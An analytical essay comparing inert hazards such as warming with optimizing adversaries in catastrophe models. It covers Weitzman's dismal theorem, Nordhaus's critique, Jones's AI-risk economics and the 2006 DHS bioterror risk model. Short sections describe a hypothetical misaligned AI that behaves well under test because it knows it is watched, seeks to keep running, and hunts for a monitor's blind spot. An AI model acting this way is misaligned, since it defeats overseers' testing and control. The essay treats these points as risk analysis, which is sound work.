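# Inert physical hazards and optimizing adversaries in models of catastrophe: climate change compared with AI

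## Hazards that do not respond and opponents that do

People use models of catastrophe to estimate how likely a rare and severe event is, how much harm it could do, and how much a society should pay to avoid it. Climate economists have built some of the most elaborate ones, which combine simple models of the climate and the economy to compare the cost of cutting emissions with the cost of living with more heat. Some people who write about the dangers of artificial intelligence reason similarly, especially when they argue that a small chance of an enormous loss can outweigh everything else in the calculation. They worry about people who use AI systems to attack others, and about misaligned AI, meaning a capable system that pursues aims its developers did not intend.

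Whether a source of harm responds to defences matters in models of catastrophe. Warming is an inert hazard, meaning a source of harm that does not change its behaviour to defeat a defence. A human attacker is an optimizing adversary, or opponent, meaning an agent whose aims conflict with the defender's and who chooses actions by how well they serve those aims, taking the defences into account. A misaligned AI could also be an opponent.

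A house is separated from a river by a wall that is four metres high except for one neglected stretch of three metres. The river rises above three metres about once in fifty years and above four metres about once in five hundred. Floodwater comes in over the low stretch because it presses on the whole length of the wall at once, but the storm that filled the river had no target. It would have come on the same night if the wall had been perfect or had never been built, and whether or not the owners were home. Anyone with a gauge upstream could have seen the water coming. If the owners raise the low stretch by a metre, the yearly chance of a flooded house falls from one in fifty to one in five hundred, where it stays.

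A burglar who wants to get into the same house also comes over the low stretch of the wall, but he chooses it because it is low. He comes on a night when the house is empty and avoids being seen when he looks it over beforehand. When the owners raise that stretch, he tries the gate. They also can't predict him from the past as they can the river, because forty quiet years may only mean that no burglar has noticed the low stretch yet.

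Let *d* be the defence, *h* the height of the river and *L*(*h*, *d*) the loss. If each height has probability *p*(*h*), the expected loss is the sum of *p*(*h*) × *L*(*h*, *d*) over all heights. The defence changes the loss at each height but not the probability of that height. The burglar, however, chooses the action that serves him best given the defence, which game theorists call his best response and write *a*\*(*d*). The loss is then *L*(*a*\*(*d*), *d*), so raising the wall changes both the loss from a given intrusion and which intrusion happens.

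### What a damage function does

A damage function is a formula that turns the size of a hazard into a loss. For a house, it might give the repair bill for each depth of floodwater. In climate economics, it usually gives the share of consumption (what people spend on goods and services, a rough stand-in for how well they live) that remains at each level of warming. The most familiar form multiplies consumption by 1/(1 + *gT*²), where *T* is the warming in degrees and *g* is a small constant. Economists choose *g* so that the formula gives a loss they find plausible at two or three degrees, then apply it to temperatures that nobody has experienced.

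In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, the economist Weitzman (2009) thought there was almost no basis for this extrapolation. He wrote that the quadratic form had no better rationale than "the comfort that economists feel from having worked with it before". He proposed exp(−*gT*²) as an alternative and pointed out that the two functions are almost indistinguishable up to about five degrees. Both leave 98 per cent of consumption at 2.5 degrees if *g* is about 0.00327 in the quadratic and 0.00323 in the exponential.

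| Warming | Consumption left under 1/(1 + *gT*²) | Consumption left under exp(−*gT*²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5°C | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| 5°C | 92.5% | 92.2% |
| 10°C | 75.4% | 72.4% |
| 20°C | 43.4% | 27.4% |

Measurements at 2.5 degrees cannot distinguish the quadratic from the exponential, but at 20 degrees the quadratic leaves people with about one and a half times as much consumption. The results also depend on the assumed loss at 2.5 degrees. If it is 3 per cent instead of 2, the quadratic leaves 34 per cent of consumption at 20 degrees and the exponential 14 per cent. At ten degrees both formulas leave nearly three quarters of consumption, although Weitzman noted that the Earth has not been that hot for hundreds of millions of years. They agree there because both start from the square of the temperature. No evidence supports that assumption at that range, so the agreement does not make the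 estimate more reliable.

Weitzman preferred the exponential function because he could see no reason why people in a ruined economy should suffer proportionally less from additional heat. Under the exponential, each further unit of squared warming removes the same fraction of remaining consumption, while under the quadratic that fraction shrinks as warming increases. In a world already 20 degrees hotter, one more degree takes about 12 per cent of remaining consumption under the exponential and about 5.5 per cent under the quadratic. He admitted that he could not prove his function was the better one, but his point was that nobody could disprove it either.

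Better data have not settled how much economic damage warming will do. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change* (Bilal and Känzig, 2024) estimates that one degree of warming cuts world output by over 20 per cent in the long run, an order of magnitude more than earlier work. *When Forecasts Meet Reality* (Emmerling, Waidelich and colleagues, 2026) finds that the most severe damage functions imply recent contractions in several countries whose economies did not shrink, though it adds that this does not necessarily invalidate the long-run projections. A leading study in *Nature* was retracted in December 2025 after critics traced much of its unusually high estimate to anomalous data for Uzbekistan (Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change*, 2025). According to Retraction Watch (2025), the revised estimate, which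 had not been peer reviewed, was a 17 per cent loss of income after 26 years instead of 19 per cent, with a wider range of uncertainty.

These disputes are about the height and shape of a curve that also shifts somewhat as people adapt. In *The Paper That Breaks Climate Economics*, Pielke (2026), a critic of the field, gives a sympathetic account of Curtin and Burgess's argument that heat cannot have affected output in India in 2015 as it did in 1965, because the economy had grown tenfold and air conditioning and irrigation had spread. On their view, nobody can recover a single damage function from historical data. Even if they are right, the curve shifts because people change, not because the heat responds to their defences. A curve fitted to past losses from burglary could go wrong for a further reason, because burglars can study the same curve and target the places where defences are weak.

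### Averages, tails and worst cases

The expected value of an uncertain event is the sum of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A one-in-fifty chance each year of a £100,000 flood has an expected cost of £2,000 a year. Raising the low stretch of wall cuts that to £200 a year, so the work is worth doing if it costs less than £1,800 a year.

Such sums are easier to work with when extreme outcomes quickly become rare. A distribution has a thin tail if the probability of an outcome falls at least exponentially as the outcome grows, and a fat tail if it falls more slowly. Human height has a thin tail. In a bell-shaped distribution, an outcome at least four standard deviations above the average is about 700 times rarer than one at least two above it. In a power law, the standard fat-tailed case, doubling the size of an event always divides its probability by the same factor.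 The tail index sets that factor. With an index of 2, an event twice as large is four times rarer, and a lower index means a fatter tail. Weitzman's rough guesses for warming over about two centuries were a 5 per cent chance of more than ten degrees and a 1 per cent chance of more than twenty, which is only a fivefold drop. He called the numbers "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates" and used them to motivate his dismal theorem, which shows that deep uncertainty about a catastrophe can make expected losses grow without bound unless a modeller imposes a limit.

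Average-case reasoning judges a defence by how it performs against typical or randomly drawn events. A lock that opens to one code in ten thousand does well by this standard because a random guess almost always fails. Worst-case reasoning judges a defence by the event that is worst for it, and the same lock is useless against a thief who has watched the owner type the code. The minimax rule applies worst-case reasoning to choices by selecting the action whose worst possible loss is smallest. If a property's owners can afford only one repair, and could lose £50,000 through the gate or £80,000 over the wall, the minimax choice is to repair the wall.

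Both statistical and worst-case reasoning can be applied to either kind of hazard. Dutch engineers design sea defences for storms far worse than any on record, and shopkeepers treat theft as a steady percentage of sales. But a river produces the worst event for a given wall only by chance, while a competent burglar tries to produce it, so people who defend against opponents have tended to plan for the worst case.

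### Two early statements of the difference

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern drew this distinction early in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), the book that founded game theory. In their example, Robinson Crusoe is alone on his island, and his results depend on his own decisions and on facts he does not control, such as the weather. He can treat those facts as fixed or, if they are uncertain, assign them probabilities and maximize his expected result. Someone who trades with other people also depends on their decisions, which they make for their own reasons. Von Neumann and Morgenstern held that he cannot describe those decisions by statistical assumptions, because the others are reasoning too, and what is sensible for each of them depends on what they expect him to do. He therefore faces several people's conflicting maximization problems at once rather than a single one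 of his own.

Insurers price burglary profitably from past claims, which is some evidence against the strong view that the choices of other people cannot be treated statistically at all. They can do this because burglars as a group change their methods slowly, and because no single burglar gains by making the insurer's tables wrong. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had in mind a contest among a few participants who watch one another closely, where past frequencies are much less useful.

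Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals, drew the same contrast in theological terms in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, revised 1954). He wrote that scientists struggle against disorder, and asked whether that disorder is a Manichaean or an Augustinian devil. The Manichaeans, followers of a religion that began in third-century Persia, believed in an evil power at war with the good. Their devil wants to win and will use any trick to do so. He keeps his policy secret and changes it to confuse us if we begin to work it out. St Augustine's devil has no power of his own and is only the absence of order, or the measure of our own weakness. Uncovering him may take all our resources, but once we have understood him, he does not change to confuse us.

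Wiener called the scientist's devil Augustinian, meaning that nature does not notice a physicist's method and change its laws in reply. A physicist can therefore fail many times, and his work is judged by his best moments. A chess player's worst moments count for more, because a single mistake may lose the game to an alert opponent. The same difference applies to defences. If a flood engineer misjudges one stretch of river, the error does harm only if high water happens to come there, and otherwise the engineer has time to find and correct it. An opponent searching for weak points will attack at the misjudged stretch.

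### Four cases

Wiener's two devils are pure types, and not every real source of catastrophe fits one or the other. Weitzman listed climate change with half a dozen other possible catastrophes, including biotechnology, asteroids, pandemics, nuclear proliferation and "runaway computer systems". He compared some of them in detail by how much is known about their worst outcomes. He thought the probabilities for asteroids were small and nearly known, because astronomers have tracked asteroids and can count past impacts. In contrast, the planet has never before received so much greenhouse gas so fast. He did not compare the hazards by whether they would respond to a defence, which would group them differently.

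The climate is a clear case of an inert hazard. Emitting less carbon dioxide makes high temperatures less likely through physical processes, and no part of the atmosphere tries to cancel the effect. Climate politics, by contrast, involves opponents who adapt. Down To Earth's *Climate damage cost up to 4 times higher*, a press account of a scientific review that appeared in October 2026, describes how those who obstruct climate policy have moved from outright denial of the science towards delay, greenwashing and digital disinformation. Opponents can be expected to change tactics when the old ones stop working, and an economic model that covers only the heat leaves them out.

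Evolving pathogens fall between inert hazards and optimizing adversaries. When doctors prescribe an antibiotic, the bacteria that survive it multiply, and in time the drug works less well. The harm therefore shifts in response to the defence, often towards where the defence is weakest, as an opponent's attack would. But bacteria do not plan. Mutation produces variants blindly, and selection keeps those that reproduce under present conditions. A bacterial population cannot hold back a resistant strain until the hospital has thrown away its other drugs, or take losses now to gain an advantage next year. In the notation of the house and the river, the probabilities depend on the defence, although nobody chooses anything. An epidemiologist can often forecast such a shift from the mutation rate and the amount of drug in use, but a similar method would be poor at forecasting what a burglar will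 do.

Human attackers study a target, wait, hide, lie, and learn from the failures of others. But they have limited money and skill, they fear prison, and most of them want something other than the greatest possible destruction. A person who uses an AI system to plan a theft or build a weapon is also a human attacker, because the aims are his, although the system may widen the range of attacks he can consider and carry out.

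Misaligned AI is the least settled of the four. An AI system can do harm without being anyone's opponent, as when a medical program misreads a certain kind of scan. A hospital can estimate how often such errors occur by testing the program on a good sample of scans. People are alarmed by the possibility of a system with aims of its own, in whatever sense a machine has aims, that can represent the defences around it and choose actions that get past them. Such a system would meet the definition of an optimizing adversary even if it had no hatred or consciousness. It could behave well during a test because it had worked out that it was being tested, which no river or bacterium can do. How closely real systems fit this description is a question of evidence.

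### Wanting harm and merely wanting something else

An opponent can respond to defences without wanting to hurt anyone. Suppose a family's house contains jewels that would bring a thief £5,000 and cost the family £6,000 to replace. It also has copper pipes that would bring him £200, but ripping them out would flood the rooms and cost the family £40,000. A burglar takes the jewels, while a vandal with a grudge goes for the pipes. Both take the defences into account, but only the vandal's aim is the exact reverse of the family's. Game theorists call such a contest zero-sum, because whatever one side gains the other loses. Minimax fits this setting best, because the family should plan for its worst outcome if the opponent is trying to bring it about.

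A vandal picks whatever costs the family most, so a burglar with the same skills and options can never cost it more. Planning for a vandal is therefore safe, but it may be very wasteful, because the family could spend a fortune protecting pipes that no thief would touch. The burglar's choice, however, depends on what else is available. If the family moves the jewels to a bank, a burglar who has already broken in may take the copper instead, and a sensible precaution then turns a £6,000 loss into a £40,000 one. So even if the family knows that his aims are mild, it also has to know what he would do if the thing he came for were gone.

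Most of the fear about misaligned AI concerns systems whose aims conflict with ours but don't include harming us. A system that tries to keep running, or to get more computing power for some task, would do harm because people stood in the way or because it gave the side effects no weight. Since it has no stake in human suffering itself, there may be arrangements that both it and its developers prefer to a fight. But if a monitor would stop the system from getting what it wants, the system has as much reason to look for the monitor's blind spot as it would if it wished us harm.

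## The view that the climate argument applies to AI as it stands

One response to the contrast between rivers and burglars is that it doesn't affect the calculation of losses, since a ruined house costs the same whoever or whatever ruined it. On this view, the argument that climate economists built for extreme warming applies to any catastrophe whose extremes nobody can bound, including misaligned AI. The best support for the view is Weitzman's dismal theorem, because its proof contains nothing about the climate. It assumes only that people have observed some quantity a limited number of times and that its worst values would ruin them.

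### The dismal theorem step by step

Weitzman considers two periods, the present and a time about two centuries away. Let *C* be future consumption per person after subtracting all damage, with today's consumption set at 1, and let *Y* be the natural logarithm of *C*. If consumption stays the same, *Y* is 0. If it halves, *Y* is about −0.7, and if it falls by 99 per cent, *Y* is about −4.6.

An extra unit of consumption matters more to the poor than to the rich. Economists often express this by valuing the extra unit at exp(−*ηY*), where *η* measures aversion to risk. With *η* = 2, which Weitzman thought plausible, people whose consumption halves value an extra unit four times as much. The average of exp(−*ηY*) over all possible futures, adjusted for the delay, is the amount of present consumption that people would give up for one more guaranteed unit in the future. Weitzman used this amount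 to gauge how much uncertainty about the future matters today.

If *Y* follows a bell curve with average *μ* and a known standard deviation *s*, the gauge is exp(−*ημ* + *η*²*s*²/2), which is finite. Extra consumption is more valuable in worse futures, but under a bell curve their probability falls so fast that the most extreme ones add almost nothing to the total.

Nobody knows *s*, which stands in for any uncertain amplifier, such as climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. People have *n* observations and a prior belief about *s*, which Weitzman writes as a distribution proportional to *s*⁻ᵏ. A larger *k* puts less prior weight on very wide spreads. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the observations into a posterior distribution, which gives a weight to each possible value of *s*. Each value has its own bell curve for *Y*, and people should use the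 weighted average of these curves. That average is a Student-t distribution, which looks almost like a bell curve in the middle. Its tails follow a power law with exponent *n* + *k*, because the widest bell curves supply nearly all the probability there, even though each of them is unlikely.

This fat tail makes the gauge infinite. Let *z* be the size of a loss in logarithms, so that *z* = 10 leaves people with about 1/22,000 of today's consumption. If *n* + *k* is 10 and *η* is 2, going from *z* = 10 to *z* = 20 makes the loss about a thousand times less likely, but makes an extra unit of consumption nearly 500 million times more valuable. The product of probability and value falls until *z* reaches (*n* + *k*)/*η*, which is 5 here, and then rises without limit. More evidence moves this turning point outwards but never removes it. With *n* + *k* at 100, it lies at *z* = 50, where consumption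 is less than a billionth of a trillionth of today's. Weitzman showed that an unknown scale also fattens the tails of distributions other than the bell curve in the same way.

Nobody can act on an infinite cost, so Weitzman put a floor under consumption, the level below which people die. He tied the floor to the value of a statistical life, which is the rate at which people trade money for small changes in their risk of dying. If 10,000 people each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, they pay $10 million in total to save one life on average. Let *λ* be this value as a multiple of consumption per person. Weitzman took 100 as a rough figure for a human life and used 1,000 as an example of something like the value of civilisation. With *η* = 2, the floor is 1/(1 + *λ*) of today's consumption, or about 1 per cent for *λ* = 100 and 0.1 per cent for *λ* = 1,000. The floor makes the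 gauge finite, but the formal theorem is that, for any *n* and *k*, the gauge still grows without bound as *λ* grows.

Weitzman gave a numerical example in which a 0.5 per cent chance of a life-ending catastrophe justifies giving up about 83 per cent of consumption to avoid it. In his utility function for *η* = 2, a life with consumption *C* has a utility of 1 + *λ* − 1/*C*, and death has a utility of zero. The most people will pay to remove a chance *q* of death is the share *w* of consumption that makes the smaller, safe consumption as good as the gamble, which gives *w* = *qλ*/(1 + *qλ*). With *q* at 0.005 and *λ* at 1,000, *qλ* is 5 and *w* is five sixths.

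| Value of life or civilisation (*λ*) | Share of consumption worth giving up to remove a 0.5% risk |
|---|---|
| 10 | 5% |
| 100 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 83% |
| 10,000 | 98% |

The answer depends only on the product of *q* and *λ*, so a tenfold error in the value of civilisation distorts it as much as a tenfold error in the probability. The example has one catastrophe with one probability rather than a fat tail, and economists who write about AI have mostly used this simpler form.

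### How much is known about the tail

Weitzman based his rough odds of extreme warming on 22 published studies of climate sensitivity. He averaged their upper ends, which gave about a 5 per cent chance of more than 7 degrees and a 1 per cent chance of more than 10. He then added the effect of the carbon that warming would release from permafrost and soils. In the standard formula, sensitivity is 1.2/(1 − *g*), where 1.2 degrees is the warming without feedbacks and *g* is the strength of the feedbacks. A sensitivity of 7 degrees corresponds to a *g* of about 0.83. By one estimate, the released carbon adds 0.067 to *g*, which raises it to 0.895 and the sensitivity to about 11.5 degrees. The same addition raises a sensitivity of 10 degrees to 22.6. Weitzman rounded these results down to a 5 per cent chance of more than 10 degrees and a 1 per cent chance of more than 20.

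He knew that warming was not the only catastrophe his theorem might apply to. His list of others included "runaway computer systems", nanotechnology and strangelets, hypothetical particles that might convert ordinary matter into more of themselves. He allowed that each might deserve its own application of the theorem, but he worried less about most of them than about the climate. He compared hazards by the size of *n* + *k*, which measures how far observation and prior reasoning together pin down the tail.

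Observations provide a good basis for estimating asteroid risk. An impact of a size that occurs once every hundred million years has about a two-in-a-million chance of happening in the next two centuries. Weitzman's 1 per cent chance of more than twenty degrees of warming is about 5,000 times higher, though he put the ratio at roughly ten thousand.

Weitzman thought there were prior reasons to doubt the fear that genes from modified crops would escape into the wild and devastate ecosystems. Natural selection has already tried countless combinations of genes over millions of years and kept only the fittest, so a plant altered for traits people like is unlikely to outcompete wild ones. Breeders can also add genes that stop the crop from reproducing. Neither reassurance applies to the climate. In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (Weitzman, 2009), he pointed out that carbon dioxide had stayed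 between about 180 and 280 parts per million for 800,000 years and had since reached 385. It had risen by 25 parts per million in a decade, more than in any thousand-year stretch of that record.

Weitzman did not apply the test to runaway computer systems, and he admitted that his ranking might be little more than raw intuition. By his criteria, though, AI looks worse than the climate. No AI catastrophe of the relevant size has occurred, so *n* is close to zero. Natural selection has not tested machine minds over millions of years, so the argument that reassured him about crops does not apply. He also thought that warming, because it is slow, leaves somewhat more time to learn and change course than a biotechnology disaster would. A fast failure of an AI system would leave even less time.

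In the strongest form of the case, the less people know about a hazard, the fatter the tail of its probability distribution and the more they should pay to avoid it. Critics and supporters disagree about whether this argument ought to work. Weitzman accepted it and thought that vague probabilities of extreme events deserve more attention because they are vague. But he based his climate figures on 22 published distributions. For AI, low *n* + *k* reflects an absence of data, and a number derived from it will mostly reflect the modeller's choice of prior and cap.

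### Nordhaus's objections

William Nordhaus, who pioneered the economics of climate change, agreed that the choice of probability distribution matters. But in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (Nordhaus, 2009), he concluded that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which fail in a wide range of uncertain situations. He set out these conditions further in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010).

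He illustrated the theorem with earthquakes. A planner who considers every earthquake with at least a 1 per cent chance each year might ban building within 100 metres of a fault. If the planner then includes earthquakes with a 0.1 per cent chance, then a 0.01 per cent chance, the safe distance usually settles. If the dismal theorem holds, the distance keeps growing, to 200, 400, then 1,000 metres, and there is no best distance. Nordhaus argued that this happens only if ruin is infinitely bad and the tail is very fat.

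Nordhaus found the first condition unrealistic. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, society should spend $10 trillion to deflect a killer asteroid even when the chance of impact is one in 10 to the power of a million. Real societies tolerate tiny chances of ruin when removing them is very expensive, so he preferred to treat ruin as extremely but finitely bad. Weitzman's floor also makes ruin finitely bad, so the two disagreed mainly about how far to trust the finite value assigned to ruin.

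For the second condition, Nordhaus used a simplified model. If the probability density of very low consumption *c* is proportional to *cᵏ*, and the worth of an extra unit is *c*⁻ᵅ, the gauge is infinite only when the risk aversion *α* is at least *k* + 1. (This *k* describes the tail directly and is not Weitzman's measure of prior knowledge.) To estimate *k*, he collected output per person for 188 countries between 1950 and 2007 and looked at falls over ten-year periods. Output fell by at least 15 per cent in 11 per cent of the periods. He estimated *k* at about 4.2 for all these falls and 2.4 for falls of more than 70 per cent. If *k* is 3, risk aversion must be at least 4 for the gauge to be infinite, which he thought was higher than people normally show.

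These disasters are poor evidence about extinction. Each country could trade with, borrow from or flee to others, and the statistics include only countries that still had an economy to measure. Nordhaus accepted that climate shocks differ from wars and revolutions but thought they raised similar problems of adaptation, trade and aid. A catastrophe that struck every country at once would remove much of that outside help.

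Nordhaus also tried to put a physical ceiling on warming. He used 400,000 years of data from the Vostok ice core in Antarctica, where carbon dioxide and temperature move together. Because warming also releases carbon dioxide, the simple relationship overstates how much warming the gas causes and so gives an upper limit. After adjusting for the stronger warming near the poles, he estimated this limit at about 10.8 degrees for a doubling of carbon dioxide, and he suggested cutting off the distribution at around 12 degrees. Such a limit removes the theorem's infinity. This is perhaps his best objection for the climate, but it does not carry over to AI, because no comparable record could give a ceiling for the power of an AI system.

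His most relevant point for AI was that the theorem puts a value on uncertainty but includes no policy for responding to it. If available technology could not deflect the largest civilisation-ending asteroids, those asteroids should not affect the deflection budget, however much they add to the expected loss. Similarly, an extreme AI scenario justifies spending on safety only to the extent that the spending makes the scenario less likely or less harmful.

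### Weitzman's reply

Weitzman answered the first version of the critique in 2009. He agreed that anyone can remove the infinity by truncating the distribution, changing the utility function or adding a floor, but the size of the finite result then depends on details of the truncation that nobody can defend with confidence. He thought that economists who leave out the tail should have to show why it is irrelevant. Nordhaus had also objected to averaging the upper ends of several studies, which is wrong if the studies independently measure the same thing. Weitzman replied that most climate scientists regard them as rival models. He said that even if the chance of more than ten degrees were 2 per cent instead of 5 per cent, it would still disturb him.

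He also argued that a reader who cannot decide between two experts should lean towards the more alarmed one. If one expert advises full fire insurance and the other advises none, the homeowner should not toss a coin, because one mistake is much worse than the other. In his example, a policymaker gives equal weight to an expert who puts the risk at 0.5 per cent and one who puts it at zero. The average is 0.25 per cent, and with *λ* at 1,000 the formula justifies giving up 71 per cent of consumption. If the policymaker gives the alarmed expert only one chance in fifty of being right, the formula still justifies giving up 9 per cent.

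Nordhaus feared this sort of result. He wrote that anyone who accepted the theorem would probably "dissolve in a sea of anxiety" over the endless terrible possibilities. Weitzman called this rhetorical excess. He counted only about half a dozen serious possibilities, and he thought the existence of other dangers did not excuse neglecting climate change. His reply works for the climate, but it also means that a supporter of the view has to estimate the danger from AI separately instead of using the probabilities for climate change.

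They also disagreed about whether people would learn in time. Nordhaus hoped that societies could watch the climate and correct course. Weitzman pointed out that about 35 per cent of any added carbon dioxide remains in the air after a century and 20 per cent after a thousand years, so a warning might come too late. He thought fat tails clearly favour stronger action, but that exactly how much more to spend depends on judgements that analysis cannot settle. Nordhaus ended his 2010 paper by remarking that, even if climate change is not the dismal event, others deserve careful attention, from earthquakes to "robotic enslavement".

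### Economic models of AI extinction

Economists who model the danger from AI have mostly left out fat tails and assumed a single catastrophe, extinction, with a given probability. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; published in *American Economic Review: Insights*, 2024), Charles Jones asks how long a society should use an AI that speeds up growth but might kill everyone. Using it for *T* years multiplies consumption by exp(*gT*), where *g* is the growth rate, and humanity survives with probability exp(−*δT*), where *δ* is the yearly risk.

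One more year of use brings extra growth *g* and a chance *δ* of losing everything. Jones measures the loss by *v*(*c*), the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, or about $250,000 for each of the forty years a middle-aged person might have left. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so *v* is about 6. The society should continue while *δ* × *v*(*c*) is less than *g*, and stop when *v*(*c*) reaches *g*/*δ*. The size of the population and the rate at which people discount the future do not affect this decision, because they scale the gain and the loss equally.

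Jones supposes that AI raises growth to 10 per cent a year, about five times the American average over the past 150 years. If the yearly risk is 1 per cent, people should keep using the AI until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. More risk-averse people reach that point sooner, because the value they place on life rises faster as they grow richer.

| Risk aversion | Years of use | Consumption multiplied by | Total extinction risk accepted |
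|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic utility) | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2 per cent, the best choice in all three cases is not to use the AI at all, because 2 per cent times 6 is more than 10 per cent. The best choice changes at a yearly risk of about 1.7 per cent. Jones wrote that his two risk figures were "completely made up", so the results show how the answer depends on the assumptions, not how large the danger is. Better medicine can change the answer, because years of life gained are in the same units as years lost to extinction and keep their value as people get richer. In slides from November 2025, Jones reports that even people with a risk aversion of 3 would accept a 25 per cent chance of extinction if AI would halve death rates.

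With a risk aversion of 2, Jones's utility function has the same form as Weitzman's, but he sets the value of life at 6, while Weitzman's example uses 1,000. Using 6 in the earlier formula makes removing a 0.5 per cent chance of extinction worth about 3 per cent of consumption instead of 83 per cent. Much of the gap arises because Jones compares a year of life with a year of consumption and assumes a permanent sacrifice, while Weitzman compares the whole value of a life, or of a civilisation, with the consumption of one period. Both approaches are defensible, and nobody can decide between them by studying AI.

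A forum post that extends *The AI Dilemma* to pausing AI development shows how easily such results change. In August 2025 its author reported that a coding error had made the program settle on a solution that was only locally optimal. After the correction, a pause was worthwhile under some assumptions that had originally implied no pause.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) values a life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's output per head. If the danger falls within the next two decades, that could justify spending about 5 per cent of GDP a year, depending on how well the spending works. In most of the cases Jones models, spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year is worthwhile even if people place no value on future generations. He compares this with the Covid pandemic, when the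 United States in effect gave up about 4 per cent of GDP to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent.

The best level of spending in the full model varies widely. According to *preventing the terminator scenario*, an investment newsletter's account of the paper, it is 5.9 per cent of GDP a year if safety work removes a fifth of the risk instead of half. Counting the welfare of later generations raises it to 29.5 per cent. The effectiveness of safety work therefore matters as much as the probability of extinction, and there is even less evidence about it.

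All these calculations treat the hazard as inert. In Weitzman's theorem, each observation comes from one distribution, whose true scale doesn't depend on how many studies people carry out or what they build. In Jones's growth model, *δ* is the same in the fortieth year as in the first. Jones describes a related model by Aschenbrenner (2020), in which the risk rises with total consumption and falls with spending on safety. In both this model and Jones's own spending model, people can reduce the danger, but the hazard does not observe the spending and look for a way round it.

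A supporter of the view can answer that the probability is the chance of extinction after everyone, including any AI, has done whatever they are going to do, just as Weitzman's *C* already includes people's adaptation to the heat. That is a reasonable way to read a single forecast, but to choose a budget, a society also has to know how the chance would change at levels of spending it has never tried. Jones's slides of August 2025 describe bad actors as one of two versions of the risk, with the example of someone using AI to design a very lethal virus that causes no symptoms for three weeks. Such a person might well choose the three weeks so that doctors would miss the virus, and could choose differently if doctors learned to test for it sooner.

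## The view that an opponent's choices must be modelled as choices

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American analysts had to estimate the risk from people who plan with the defences in mind, like the virus designer in Jones's example, so that the government could decide which vaccines to buy and which ports to guard. Many began with probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers had developed for nuclear reactors. It breaks an accident into a chain of events, gives each event a probability, and adds up the expected losses over all possible chains. Critics in the same profession argued that the method produces bad advice about intelligent adversaries such as terrorists, who look at the defences before they decide what to do.

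### The bioterrorism assessment of 2006

The dispute was sharpest over a computer model that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) used for its first assessment of biological threats, completed in 2006. A presidential directive of 2004 had called for such an assessment every two years. At the department's request, a committee of the National Research Council, then the research arm of the US National Academies, reviewed the model and published its findings in 2008 as *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*.

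In one chapter of that report, the National Academies' *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, the committee explained how the model worked. DHS had based it on studies of reactor safety. Its core was an event tree with seventeen stages, a diagram that starts from a single event and splits at each stage into the possible outcomes. Each path through the tree is one possible course of an attack. The analysts allowed four frequencies of attack, then eight kinds of target, then 28 pathogens, which makes 896 combinations. All seventeen stages together could produce about a billion. Many paths ended early, for instance because the attackers failed to produce the pathogen, and the largest tree for a single pathogen had 192,928 paths.

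Experts supplied a range of probabilities for each outcome. The program drew one value from each range, multiplied the values along every path, combined the result with an estimate of deaths, and repeated this 500 times for each pathogen. It took several days to run, according to slides published by NISS, an American institute for statistics. The pathogens were then ranked by expected deaths. DHS divided all the results by a single number, which it did not show, so that the averages added up to 1. A reader could see that one pathogen carried twice the risk of another, but not whether that risk was ten deaths or ten million, so nobody could use the ranking to judge whether a vaccine was worth its price.

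In twelve of the seventeen stages, the attackers would choose the outcome, such as the target. In the other five, the authorities had a chance to detect or stop them. DHS assigned fixed probabilities to the outcomes at every stage, as an engineer does for a valve sticking. The committee considered this the basic flaw and wrote that the probability of an opponent's action should be "an output of analysis, not an input".

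An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose experts think there is a 90 per cent chance that a group will use method X, which would kill 100 people, and a 10 per cent chance that it will use method Y, which would kill 10,000. An event tree gives 1,090 expected deaths. But if the group wants to kill as many people as possible and knows these figures, it will use Y and kill 10,000. The estimated benefit of defences also changes. In the event tree, making X harmless saves 90 lives on average, and making Y harmless saves 1,000. Against this group, making X harmless saves no lives, and making Y harmless saves 9,900, because the group would switch to X and kill 100.

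In *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, five members of the committee (Parnell, Borio and colleagues 2008) argued the point using the attacks of September 2001. They imagined that experts had used such a tree beforehand. The experts would have given a small probability to al-Qaeda choosing the World Trade Center and another to its using airliners as weapons. Even after multiplying these probabilities by the number of deaths, they would have dismissed the risk as insignificant.

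Multiplying small probabilities is not itself a mistake. Any detailed story about the future is unlikely, including an earthquake of a given size in a given town on a given day, and an event tree allows for this by adding up the probabilities of many stories. The analogy works instead because the small numbers would have reflected how little the experts knew about a choice that al-Qaeda had already thought through.

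In response to a draft of the report, DHS (2008) said that its experts had already taken terrorists' aims into account when they gave their probabilities, a defence that other analysts have developed further. It also said that only one of the mathematical errors the committee alleged was real, and that it had not affected the results. The committee still advised the government not to base decisions on the model until DHS had corrected it. When the final report appeared, DHS promised to take up every recommendation that was "credible, substantiated and actionable".

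### What the committee wanted instead

The committee set out its remedies in the National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*. The simplest keeps most of the 2006 tree. Where the tree branches on a terrorist's decision, the analyst replaces the probabilities with the assumption that he chooses the branch with the highest expected damage. Chance events keep their probabilities, and so do the defender's moves, because the terrorist is uncertain about both. The analyst also drops the stage for repeated attacks, because the committee believed that a first attack would change every assumption behind the model.

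The committee also recommended red teaming, in which people play the terrorists and try to win. Red teaming is a cheap way to find weaknesses that the defenders have overlooked. But the government cannot tell from a red team's success whether to spend its next million on vaccines or detectors.

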